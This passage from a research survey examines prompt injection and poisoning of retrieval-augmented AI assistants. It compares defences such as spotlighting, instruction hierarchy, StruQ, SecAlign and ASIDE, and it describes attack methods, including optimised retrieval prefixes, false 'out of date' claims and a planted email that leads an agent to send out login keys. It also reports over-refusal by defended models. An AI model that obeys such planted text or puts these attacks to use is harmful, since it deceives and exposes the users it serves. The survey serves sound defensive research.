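Next, they applied the classifier to user messages from 200 real conversations, after replacing the user markers with tool markers. In the four models they tested, which have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, the classifier still gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88% and the tool role less than 20%. The style of the messages therefore influenced how the models represented them more than the markers did.

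This representation also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a request to send out a private file. The request was always the same, but the text around it varied. The attack succeeded in 2% of the trials in which the classifier rated the request least like user text, and in 70% of those in which it rated the request most like user text. The surrounding text may also have made the request more persuasive in other ways, so the trials do not prove that the representation alone caused the difference.

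Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *Readable Before Actionable* that models do represent the difference between an order and a quotation. They placed the same command, such as a sum to calculate, after a request either to execute it or to summarise it as a note, with and without quotation marks. A classifier distinguished the two uses from the vectors of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, with an AUROC of about 0.92. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen instruction above a randomly chosen piece of data, so 0.5 is chance. A classifier given only features such as length and punctuation reached 0.51.

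The two findings are compatible. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the user's words explained what to do with the command, so the model could infer the distinction from their meaning. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the style suggested one source and the marker suggested another. A model can therefore represent what a text appears to be without reliably representing where it came from.

Even when a model represents the distinction between retrieved text and instructions, it may not act on it. Yu and colleagues changed the component of a Qwen model's internal state that corresponds to this distinction and checked whether the model then chose a different tool. The change never altered the choice in layers 8 to 16, but it did in 82% to 98% of cases in layers 18 to 22, although a classifier could already read the distinction in earlier layers. The prompts contained no attacks, so the experiment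 shows where the distinction can affect an action but not whether the model uses it to resist an injection.

It is also uncertain how far the results of Ye and colleagues extend to other models. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted their method to detect injections in Qwen and Gemma models and obtained AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.82 in a test it describes as exploratory.

Some of the newest models appear to give less weight to what a search tool returns. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents on questions that the available passages could not answer. When the search tool returned a refusal, agents using Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 83.7% of the time, compared with 24.4% when it returned ordinary results. An instruction in the prompt raised the rate only to 32.3%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the refusal raised the rate from 1.4%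 to 3.2%, while the prompt raised it to 17.3%. These two models gave more weight to the prompt than to the tool, as the order of roles requires, but the refusal was correct, and they kept answering questions without evidence.

### When the user wants a retrieved instruction followed

People can usually tell an order from a quotation by its meaning, and a sufficiently capable model might learn to do so reliably. But the model also has to decide whether to carry out the order, and the meaning may not be enough to decide this, for example when the assistant retrieves the sentence "Always attach form B" in connection with travel claims.

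| Source of the sentence | The user's request | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Current travel rules | "How do I claim my train fare?" | Tell the user to attach form B |
| Current travel rules | "Submit my claim for me." | Attach form B |
| Current travel rules | "Summarise the travel rules." | Mention form B but attach nothing |
| A supplier's email | "Submit my claim for me." | Not attach form B on the supplier's word |

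The sentence is an order in every case. An assistant that ignores all instructions in retrieved text would submit an incomplete claim, and one that follows them all would let a supplier decide which forms the company sends. The right action depends on the user's request and on whether the author has authority over travel claims. The request is in the context window, but reliable information about the author may not be. Chunking can remove the author's name, and a supplier can write "according to the travel rules" in an email.

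The separation score of Zverev and colleagues counts it as a failure whenever the model carries out a request in the data. That is reasonable for the question about crows but wrong for form B when the user wants the claim submitted.

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 60 tasks, each with at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. They point out that the same instruction deserves more trust in the official part of a page than in a customer review. Two filters meant to remove malicious instructions also reacted to the helpful ones, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell almost to zero. Earlier benchmarks contained few helpful instructions, so a defence could ignore every instruction in outside text and still appear useful.

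Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested whether a model takes the user's request into account. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails that differ in one clause, where the sender either claims that the assistant already has authorisation to reply or makes a neutral request. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B replied in more than 97% of cases when the user had asked for replies. When the user had asked only for something like a summary, it still replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authorisation and 49.8% of the neutral ones. The false claim therefore made little difference, and the model's main error was to act on ordinary requests from senders without the user's permission.

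The two researchers also argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without blocking some legitimate actions. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. If the assistant accepts such claims, it can fall for a false one, but if it rejects them all, it will also reject genuine approvals. A better policy would first identify the instructions in a text and then decide which to follow. However, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), AI agents have no established equivalent of the rules that conventional software uses for this decision.

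Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian assume that the assistant cannot check the claim. In a company, it often could if the developer gave it access to the right records. The accounting system may show whether the head of department approved the refund, and the document system may show whether the personnel department published the rule about form B.

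## How far can prompt format and training restore the separation?

Developers can describe the difference between instructions and retrieved text in the prompt, train the model to act on it, or encode it in the model's input embeddings. All three methods require the application to label the text correctly first.

### Delimiters and reminders

Delimiters, such as triple quotation marks, show where retrieved text begins and ends. A reminder is a sentence that tells the model to ignore any instructions in that text. Both add only a few tokens to the prompt and work with any model.

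*StruQ* (Chen, Piet et al., 2024) tested such measures on Llama-7B, a small Meta model. In 208 tasks, the attack added a fake finished answer to the end of the data, followed by a new request to print a certain word.

| Measure added to the prompt | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Delimiters around the data | 85% |
| Reminder before the data | 83% |
| A worked example of ignoring an injection | 48% |
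| The task repeated after the data | 39% |

Repeating the task helped most, probably because the developer's words then came last, which fits Yi and colleagues' finding about position.

In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests at Microsoft. Attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo succeeded about 60% of the time. A warning barely changed this rate, and delimiters cut it by about half. They still advise against delimiters, because an attacker who learns which ones are used can write them into a document. Worked examples lowered the rate to below 5%, but they distrust this result because such examples tend to resemble the attacks in the test.

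### Spotlighting

Spotlighting, the method that Hines and colleagues recommend instead, changes the untrusted text throughout, so that every part of it carries a sign of its source. In the variant called datamarking, the application replaces each space with a special character and explains this in the developer's instructions. The chunk about travel claims would then reach the model like this:

> Staff^must^submit^travel^claims^within^30^days^of^the^journey.

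A second variant, encoding, converts the whole text into a notation such as base64, which represents any data with 64 characters. Capable language models can read the encoded text directly, although people need a tool to decode it.

Hines and colleagues tested datamarking and encoding on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a version of an order to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, datamarking reduced the attack success rate from at least 50% to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to 0%. When the model answered questions about them, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them badly because the model made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 still did well on most of the tests with encoded text.

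An attacker who knows the marking character could use it too, so Hines and colleagues suggest drawing a new marker at random for every request. If the marker has *k* characters drawn from a set of *N*, the chance of guessing it is 1/*N*^*k*, or one in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20. They also suggest inserting markers at random points, since an attack without spaces would otherwise remain unmarked. If the encoding is a simple letter substitution, an attacker can write text that it turns into a readable instruction. Hines and colleagues believe that base64 prevents this. But their experiments used only the fixed keyword attacks, so the low rates are weak evidence about an attacker who prepares for the defence.

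It is also unclear whether spotlighting works by showing the model where a text came from. Hines and colleagues suspect it moves the text into a different region of the model's internal representations, but say they have no clear explanation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version for emails that inserts a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body. This version worked mainly by splitting the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection. According to the paper, it is therefore likely to protect less well against attacks in some other languages. If splitting tokens is the main effect, spotlighting makes some instructions harder to recognise without making their source much clearer.

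### The instruction hierarchy

A prompt can only state the rule that retrieved text has no authority, but training can make the model more likely to follow it. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize system text over user text, and user text over tool text. The model should follow a lower-level instruction if it is "aligned", meaning that it serves the purpose of the higher-level ones. It should ignore other lower-level instructions, or refuse if it cannot continue without following them.

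Wallace and colleagues trained the model on both aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and spread these over several levels. The model learned to write the same poem as if the whole request had come from the developer. For misaligned instructions, it learned to give the answer it would have given without seeing them. To simulate planted passages, the team trained a second model to write injections, then inserted these into search results and used the original answers as targets.

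Robustness improved by up to 63% over a model that had the same training without these examples. That figure is for users' attempts to extract the developer's instructions, so it does not measure resistance to planted passages. Robustness also rose by up to 34% on attacks that the team had left out of the training data, such as injections through tools other than web search. Scores on general ability tests stayed about the same, but the model refused more harmless requests in two tests built to resemble attacks. Explaining the ranking in a system message, without the training, worked much less well.

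Wallace and colleagues simplified the problem by treating every instruction in search results or tool output as misaligned. This rule also excludes legitimate instructions, such as the one to attach form B, and they say that the handling of conflicting instructions could be refined. The ranking does not help when an application pastes retrieved passages into the user's message, because the passages then get the user's rank.

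A finer ranking could help with form B by placing the personnel department's handbook above a supplier's email. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains five levels and penalises more serious violations more heavily. It reports that no earlier published recipe went beyond three or four levels. However, more levels require more labels, and the application would have to know which rank each document deserves.

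### StruQ and SecAlign

In *StruQ*, Chen and colleagues propose giving language models one input for the developer's instructions and another for data. Telephone companies made a similar change. Early payphones sent a 2,600-hertz tone along the voice line to signal that a caller had hung up, and callers discovered that they could make free calls by playing the same tone into the handset. The companies solved the problem by separating the signals from the voices.

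StruQ puts reserved tokens between the instruction and the data, and filters out anything in the data that would produce these tokens, so a document cannot contain a genuine marker. The model still receives both parts as one sequence, so it also has to learn what the markers mean. Half of its training examples were ordinary tasks. In the other half, Chen and colleagues added a second instruction to the data if the example had any, and the target answer ignored that instruction.

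With this defence, each manual attack on Llama-7B and Mistral-7B succeeded at most 2% of the time, and the models remained about as useful as before. On a test that compares answers with those of a reference model, Llama's win rate went from 67.2% to 67.6% and Mistral's from 80.0% to 78.7%. An attack that used the model's internal calculations to search for effective wording still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral, down from 97% and 99%. The same search succeeded every time when Chen and colleagues used it against an earlier defence from the BIPIA project, which also trains a model with delimiters.

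Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, attribute this weakness to the training target. StruQ makes the right answer more probable, but a language model has so many possible answers that this hardly lowers the probability of the wrong one. SecAlign therefore shows the model both. Suppose the developer asks for the deadline for travel claims, and the retrieved text contains the 30-day rule followed by "What is the capital of Peru?" The preferred answer *y*_w is "30 days" and the rejected answer *y*_l is "Lima". For the whole input *x*, training minimises

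$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a copy of it from before training, σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)), and *β* is 0.1. At the start the models are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training lowers the log-probability of "Lima" by 50 and leaves that of "30 days" unchanged, the loss falls to about 0.007. The method needs no human judgement, because a program can build all the examples from an existing set of tasks and answers.

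| Success rate of the strongest attack | Undefended | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

The attacks in this table include searches with full access to the model, a type of attack that was not in the training data. SecAlign did not measurably reduce the model's usefulness in the team's test of general questions.

### What larger tests of SecAlign found

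The earlier good result for usefulness did not hold on agent tasks. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied the SecAlign training to Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks with tools. Without an attack, the undefended model completed 59.8% of the tasks, while the SecAlign version completed 6.2%.

One cause was the position of the injections in training. SecAlign had always put them at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an AgentDojo task, the last instruction is often the user's request. When asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, a model trained this way produced an empty answer. Chen and colleagues therefore moved about half the injections to the beginning of the data. In their comparison, this change alone raised the share of completed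 tasks from 15.5% to 84.5%.

Chen and colleagues also trained the model on answers it had written itself before the defence was added. Training it on answers from GPT-5, a stronger model, made it less secure than training it on its own. SEP, a test built by Zverev and colleagues, measures separation by adding harmless extra requests. The model carried out 36.2% of these requests after training on GPT-5's answers and 4.0% after training on its own. Chen and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar answers divert training towards imitating another style.

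With both changes, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the undefended model. The largest loss on eight tests of usefulness was 2.7 percentage points. The defended model completed more tasks than the undefended one, but this gain seems specific to this version of Llama, since three other models lost between one and about two points. The defence did not make the model ignore all commands. When the user asked it to rephrase imperative sentences, it did so correctly in 78.9% of cases, whereas the undefended model did so in only 19.8% and often obeyed the sentences instead.

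The improved model did much worse against an adaptive attacker with access to the weights. The attack succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 98.1% without a defence and 53.8% with the original SecAlign. The original method had looked far stronger on the smaller models in its own paper, but the two tests also differ in other ways. Few attackers can see a commercial model's internal calculations, but anyone can download an open model and prepare an attack on it.

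### ASIDE

Zverev, who led the work on the separation score, has since tried to build the distinction into the model. In an ordinary model the word "submit" starts with the same vector whether it comes from the developer or from a web page. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, keep this vector *e* for instructions and rotate it for data:

$$e_{\text{instruction}}=e,\qquad e_{\text{data}}=Re$$

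The rotation *R* groups the vector's entries into pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so (0.8, 0.6) becomes (−0.6, 0.8). The rotated vector has the same length as the original and is perpendicular to it, so each token's role is visible from the first layer. The application assigns the roles, and text in a document cannot change them.

Zverev and colleagues applied ASIDE to six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, without any attacks. The control models had the same training, with special markers and an explanation in the prompt. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. Usefulness scores hardly changed, except that Mistral's dropped on one of two tests.

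| Average attack success rate of six models | Control | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, program code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ attacks, similar to the training tasks | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ attacks, different from the training tasks | 45.0% | 36.0% |

Some failures are not visible in the averages. On the last test, for example, the rate for Llama 2 7B rose from 45.3% to 50.2%. The tests used fixed attacks in single-turn conversations, so they do not show what an adaptive attacker could achieve against an agent.

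A further experiment supports the claim that the rotation itself causes the improvement. Giving an injected request the vectors of instructions, with nothing else changed, made the model carry it out almost twice as often. An earlier method that adds a learned vector to data tokens, instead of rotating them, provided almost no protection. In a model trained with that method, a simple classifier could separate instructions from data perfectly at the first layer, but no better than in an ordinary model at later layers. With ASIDE, the two remained easier to separate in the later layers. But ASIDE doesn't force the model to use this distinction, because data tokens still contribute to the answer through attention.

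### Where current models stand

Commercial developers combine several defences and publish few details, so outsiders can compare only the results. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen et al.) tests commercial and open models against the same attacks. InjecAgent, like AgentDojo, tests agents that use tools.

| Attack success rate | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.4% | 22.7% | 37.4% |
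| GPT-5 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.9% | 0.1% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.3% | 0.2% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 26.7% | 22.9% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with Meta-SecAlign | 2.2% | 2.3% | 6.4% |

Qwen3.6-27B is an open model from April 2026. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are older, and their successors may have different rates. The figures for the commercial systems may reflect filters outside the model. None of the attacks in the table was adaptive. The SEP tests used six techniques to make the extra request more prominent. In AgentDojo, the injection appeared in a single turn of the data.

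GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro almost never carried out the injected actions in the two agent benchmarks, but they answered most of the harmless extra requests in SEP. Their developers may have trained them to resist typical attacks on agents without teaching them a general rule about the source of an instruction. The developers may also see no harm in answering an innocent question that appears in a document. But in a RAG assistant, a planted request to mention a certain supplier in every answer can let an outsider influence what employees read, even though the request is harmless by most standards.

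### Low rates and repeated attempts

An attack success rate usually describes a single attempt, but an attacker can make many. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

At a rate of 1%, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The attacker passes even odds at the 69th attempt.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
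|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 18.1% | 86.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

In a RAG system, the attacker may get extra attempts without further effort, because each question that retrieves a planted passage gives it another chance to work. If half of 100 relevant questions retrieve the passage and the model follows its instruction 1% of the time, the probability of at least one success is about 39%. One success may be enough if the instruction makes the model send out a confidential file, while one distorted summary among hundreds may do little damage.

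Real attempts are rarely independent. A rate of 1% on a benchmark can mean that every attack works 1% of the time, or that one attack in a hundred always works. In the second case, repeating a failed attack achieves nothing, but an attacker who tries a hundred different ones will probably succeed. An attacker who can see the results will also drop the wording that fails, so the success rate can rise from one attempt to the next. A developer who reports a rate should state how many attempts the attacker had and whether the attacker could learn from them.

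### Can training close the gap?

The argument for optimism is that attacks succeed less often against newer models. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate for OpenAI's models fell from 20.4% with GPT-4o to 0.2% with GPT-5. Google's fell from 27.9% to 2.3%, though this compares a small model with a larger one. Wallace and colleagues expected in 2024 that much more training data would bring large improvements and also reduce unnecessary refusals. Meta-SecAlign shows that training on simple, general examples can protect a model in agent tasks that were not part of its training, with little loss of usefulness.

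The same developers are cautious about determined attackers. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks, and left open whether language models can become robust enough for agents in high-stakes work. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues conclude that prompt injection "is not solved". Many published defences have performed worse under adaptive testing than first reported. Hines and colleagues think the lasting remedy is a separate channel for instructions, as in the telephone network, but see no straightforward way to build one into current architectures. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre also doubts that a complete cure exists.

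Both sides can accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether further training will make the remaining failures rare enough. The answer depends on how much harm a failure would do. A 1% failure rate may be acceptable for an assistant that only summarises public web pages. An assistant that can email contracts needs a limit that holds even when the model obeys an injection. Wallace and colleagues themselves regard controls outside the model, such as asking the user to approve an action, as a complement to training. Developers can also add separate classifiers that screen passages before the model reads them.

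Even perfect separation would leave much of the problem unsolved. Xu and colleagues point out that neither training a model to behave well nor detecting injections prevents corpus poisoning, manipulation of the search, or extraction of private documents. For example, a false deadline in a supplier's email contains no instruction that the model could ignore.

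## What does it take for a planted document to change the answer?

A false deadline in a supplier's email can stay in the corpus for years without misleading anyone. It changes an answer only if the search returns it for someone's question and the model then relies on it. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Let *q* be the question, *p* the planted passage, *D* the rest of the corpus and *a*\* the answer the attacker wants. The conditions are

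$$p\in R_k(q,\,D\cup\{p\})\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{LLM}(q,\{p\})=a^*$$

Here *R*ₖ stands for the *k* chunks that the search returns, and LLM(*q*, {*p*}) is the model's answer when *p* is the only passage in its context window.

The first condition is essentially what Arzanipour and colleagues count as a successful attack. The second is a simplification, because in a real system *p* usually shares the context window with other chunks, and a passage that produces the false answer alone may fail to do so next to a correct one. Zou and colleagues only expect such a passage to make the false answer more likely, so an experiment has to check the final answer as well.

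The two conditions can pull in different directions. A passage that merely repeats the question would rank very high but contain no answer, while a passage written only to persuade the model might rank too low. Zou and colleagues therefore compose each planted passage from two parts, one for the search and one for the model. The overall success rate is then a product:

$$\Pr[\text{success}]=\Pr[p\text{ retrieved}]\times\Pr[a^*\mid p\text{ retrieved}]$$

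If the search returns the planted passage for 90% of the relevant questions and the model adopts its claim in half of those cases, the attack succeeds for 45% of the questions.

### Getting into the top k

In the train fare example, the question has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the system retrieves two chunks: A, with the 30-day deadline and a similarity of 0.96, and B, on payment dates, with 0.64. Suppose an attacker adds a passage that gives a deadline of ten days and has the vector (0.7, 0.7, 0.14). Its length is almost exactly 1, so its similarity to the question is

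$$0.8\times 0.7+0.6\times 0.7+0\times 0.14=0.98$$

The planted passage ranks first, A moves to second, and B drops out. The model now reads two different deadlines. If the attacker adds another passage with a similarity of 0.97, A drops out too, so the correct deadline is no longer in the context window.

The planted document had a similarity of 0.98, but anything above B's 0.64 would have been enough for it to be retrieved. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) calls this threshold, the similarity of the *k*-th best clean document, the competition level of the corpus.

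Chang and colleagues tested how often an attacker can get a malicious text through the search step in 11 public corpora of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 questions per corpus, they added one text, a general command to answer "Yes" to any question, and checked whether it was among the top five results. The search never returned the command on its own. The researchers then put a few tokens in front of it that they had optimised for similarity to the question. With five to ten such tokens, the search returned the text almost every time in seven of the corpora. In two harder corpora, one of web passages and one of arguments, it typically returned the text more than 80% of the time with about 15 tokens.

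To run the optimisation, the attacker only has to submit texts to the embedding model and receive their vectors, a service that OpenAI and others sell to anyone. The attacker needs no access to the corpus or the model's internals. The optimisation cost between $0.21 and $0.76 per question across the services tested. The attacker also does not need the user's exact words, because rephrasing the questions lowered the retrieval rate by less than 10% in most of the corpora.

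The number of documents made no visible difference, but the competition level did. In a medical corpus with an average level of about 0.64, the attack never failed. Among the web passages, the average level was 0.82 for questions where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. By this measure, a subject that the company handbook covers in one sentence is easier to attack than one that fifty documents cover.

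Chang and colleagues also compared eight embedding models on a single corpus of financial questions. The attack worked almost perfectly against each model when the attacker had optimised the text for that model, and less reliably otherwise. Text optimised for a small Qwen model reached the top five results of an OpenAI model only 10% of the time, while text optimised for the OpenAI model averaged 74% across the models tested. Keeping the choice of embedding model secret therefore gives an operator some protection, but not enough to rely on. All of these tests used vector search alone. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that keyword search and rerankers, which many products add, might reduce the success rates.

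The finding that plain text never reached the top five applies to commands unrelated to the question. Ordinary false documents are retrieved much more easily. In *Rag 'n Roll*, De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024) had GPT-4 write a false article for each of 119 questions and added it, without any optimisation, to a corpus of about 3,100 documents. On average, about two of the six retrieved chunks came from the false article. Having only one correct document to compete with made this easier, but the subject probably mattered more, because a lie about travel claims is close in meaning to a question about travel claims. An attacker who only wants to cause a wrong answer can therefore get a document retrieved more easily than one who wants the model to read an unrelated command.

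### From the context window to the answer

*PoisonedRAG* became the standard reference for this kind of attack by showing that five planted passages per question, in a corpus of 2,681,468 clean texts, produced the attacker's chosen false answer 97% of the time on Natural Questions. The attacker could not read the corpus, query the model or inspect the retriever. The system gave the model only five passages per question, so the planted ones could take all five places despite the size of the corpus.

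*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 50 of these questions in a clean corpus. For most of them, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer, so five planted passages would outnumber the supporting ones. The paper therefore allowed the attacker only one passage per question and compared several attacks, including its own, CorruptRAG. The table gives the results for 100 questions from Natural Questions, with GPT-4o as the model.

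| Content of the single planted passage | Retrieved | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Text optimised only for similarity to the question | 100% | 2% |
| A passage supporting the false answer (PoisonedRAG) | 99% | 52% |
| A command to give the false answer | 90% | 67% |
| A claim that the correct answer is out of date (CorruptRAG) | 98% | 89% |

In the first row, the search returned the planted passage every time, but the passage almost never changed the answer, so counting retrievals is misleading. With one planted passage, PoisonedRAG succeeded 52% to 69% of the time across the four OpenAI models tested, far below its 97% with five. CorruptRAG reached 85% to 97%, depending on the model and the version of the attack. Its passage gives the model a reason to disregard the other four retrieved passages. Raising the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 30 hardly lowered its success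 rate. The attacker has to know the correct answer, but can easily get it by asking the assistant first.

De Stefano and colleagues found lower rates because their system usually had the correct document available and their attacks were mostly designed to improve a document's rank. They used Llama3-8B, a small Meta model, and sorted its answers into four groups.

| Answer contains | No attack | Ordinary false article | Most successful optimised article |
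|---|---|---|---|
| Only the correct answer | 74.8% | 42.9% | 38.7% |
| Only the false answer | 0% | 19.3% | 38.7% |
| Both | 0% | 18.5% | 19.3% |
| Neither | 25.2% | 19.3% | 3.4% |

The best attack therefore succeeded about 39% of the time, or 58% if answers with both claims count. Whether they should count depends on the case. An employee who reads "30 days, although another document says ten" at least knows that the documents disagree. But if an answer gives two phone numbers for a bank and one belongs to a fraudster, seeing both may not help the reader much.

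Several of the optimised articles did no better than the ordinary one, partly because chunking could separate the words that matched the search from the false claim. De Stefano and colleagues also looked for safer settings, combining GPT-4 with larger chunks and retrieving twelve chunks instead of six. With the ordinary false article, the share of purely correct answers rose from 42.9% to 68.9%. The share of purely false answers stayed at about a fifth, so the safer settings mainly turned mixed and empty answers into correct ones.

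The balance between false and correct documents had a clearer effect. Two ordinary false documents were about as effective as one optimised document, and six raised the success rate to about 60% when only one correct document was available. With four correct documents, the rate fell to about 45%. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added correct passages to the context. PoisonedRAG's success rate with one planted passage fell from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80%. Adding correct passages helps much less when the planted passage explains away the contradiction. Some defences use certified voting to provide a guarantee when most passages are correct, but a rule that appears only once in a company's files lacks that majority.

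Chang and colleagues also tested whether their optimised texts changed the final answer. They used a simple RAG system with 11 open models, including Qwen3 models from 2025. Success rates were often close to 100% with a single text containing the command to answer "Yes". Models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable, and larger models were no safer.

Their second test used an email assistant based on GPT-4o that could search a mailbox, send messages and run programs. They took one person's mail from the archive of the former energy company Enron, generated ten plausible questions about it, and added one malicious email per question. In the forced-answer test, the search returned the malicious email every time, but GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in only 2% to 16% of trials. An email designed to make the assistant run a program and send out the user's secret login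 keys succeeded in 2% to 4% of trials.

The last figure rose to between 72% and 80% when several GPT-4o agents divided the work among themselves. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent that ran programs received the script from another agent, without the email or the user's question, and so had little information for detecting the attack. These percentages are based on only ten questions from one mailbox, and the rates varied considerably between the five repetitions. In a comparison where the malicious text was in the context from the start, the attack succeeded 58% of the time. The increase from one agent to several is too large to be an accident of the sample, but the 80% figure is weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed against other assistants.

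### Why a false statement needs no hidden instruction

Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer 89% of the time after reading a false statement and 67% of the time after reading a command. The two attacks also respond differently to defences. When the researchers told a model to disregard instructions in the retrieved text, the command's success rate fell from 78% to 63%, while that of CorruptRAG, the false-statement attack, stayed at 94%. They then had a language model screen the passages for injected instructions. It caught 95% of the commands but only 10% of the CorruptRAG passages, which contain no instructions, and in the CorruptRAG test it also rejected 20% of the harmless passages. Other filters look for different signs of poisoning.

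De Stefano and colleagues give an example from Gemini, Google's assistant, which can search a user's Gmail. A user receives an email from a stranger who claims to be one of her contacts and announces a new name and address. When she later asks for that contact's address, Gemini gives her the stranger's. De Stefano and colleagues don't report how often this works. But the email looks like a genuine change-of-address notice, and an assistant that ignored such notices would give out old addresses.

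Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would report the supplier's ten-day deadline, because it would treat the sentence as data. Every method in the previous section, from delimiters to ASIDE, is meant to stop the model from obeying retrieved text, and none checks whether the text is true.

A capable model can sometimes detect a false statement that contradicts what it learned in training. For example, *PoisonedRAG* includes a passage that names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI, which many models would recognize as false. A false deadline for a company's travel claims would be harder to detect, because the real deadline is unlikely to be in any training data. The benchmarks mostly use questions about public facts from Wikipedia and the web, so they may underestimate how easily an attacker can change answers about private matters.

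The model also can't always prefer the handbook to the email, because it may have no reliable label for either. A document's claim to be more recent is then hard to dismiss, because company rules change and the newest document is often right.

It is uncertain how much the newest models have improved in this respect. The low AgentDojo rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro measure how often they obey injected commands, and the newest models that Zhang and colleagues tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024. Across the four models in their tests, CorruptRAG's success rate did not fall steadily from older to newer models. Training against injections teaches a model to ignore requests, and there is no obvious reason why it should also teach the model to doubt a plausible date.

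A false statement can affect the answers to questions that the attacker did not have in mind. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a passage claiming that we live in the 19th century. In the first version of CorruptRAG, the passage is little more than the question followed by the two answers. It changes the answer to "What century do we live in?" but not to "Are we living in the 19th century?" In the second version, a language model rewrites the claim as a coherent piece of knowledge, so that it also affects the answers to related questions. Both versions worked about equally well on the original questions.

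### Steering opinion across a topic

Many questions have no single correct answer. Someone who wants to influence opinion on a topic such as genetic testing has to affect the answers to dozens of questions, most of them unknown in advance. *Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied such an attacker using articles from ProCon, a website that collects arguments for and against controversial proposals. For each topic, GPT-4o wrote up to 40 questions that users might ask.

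Gong and colleagues tested an attacker who edits existing articles. For each topic, they took five that already argued for the attacker's side but ranked low, and made small changes so that the search would return them for as many of the questions as possible. The changes were meant to preserve the articles' facts and position. With one common retriever, the attacker's side's share of the top three results rose by 22 to 26 percentage points. The attack had less effect on other retrievers.

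A larger model rated each answer as opposed (0), neutral (1) or in favour (2). The ratings before and after the attack differed by an average of 0.49 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 with Llama-3.1-8B. About half of this difference came from the models' normal variation between runs, which adds to the score because the measure counts changes in either direction. Gong and colleagues subtracted the variation in a clean corpus, which left 0.26 and 0.24. This is about as much as if one answer in four had moved a single step, say from neutral to in favour. PoisonedRAG, which they adapted to the same task, achieved 0.09 and 0.10.

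Gong and colleagues also report an experiment in which users' views on controversial topics shifted by more than 16% after they used the poisoned assistant. *FlippedRAG* (2025), which describes a related attack, reports that changing very few documents shifted the opinions expressed by the system by 50% on average. The two studies use different measures, so *FlippedRAG*'s larger number does not mean that its attack is stronger.

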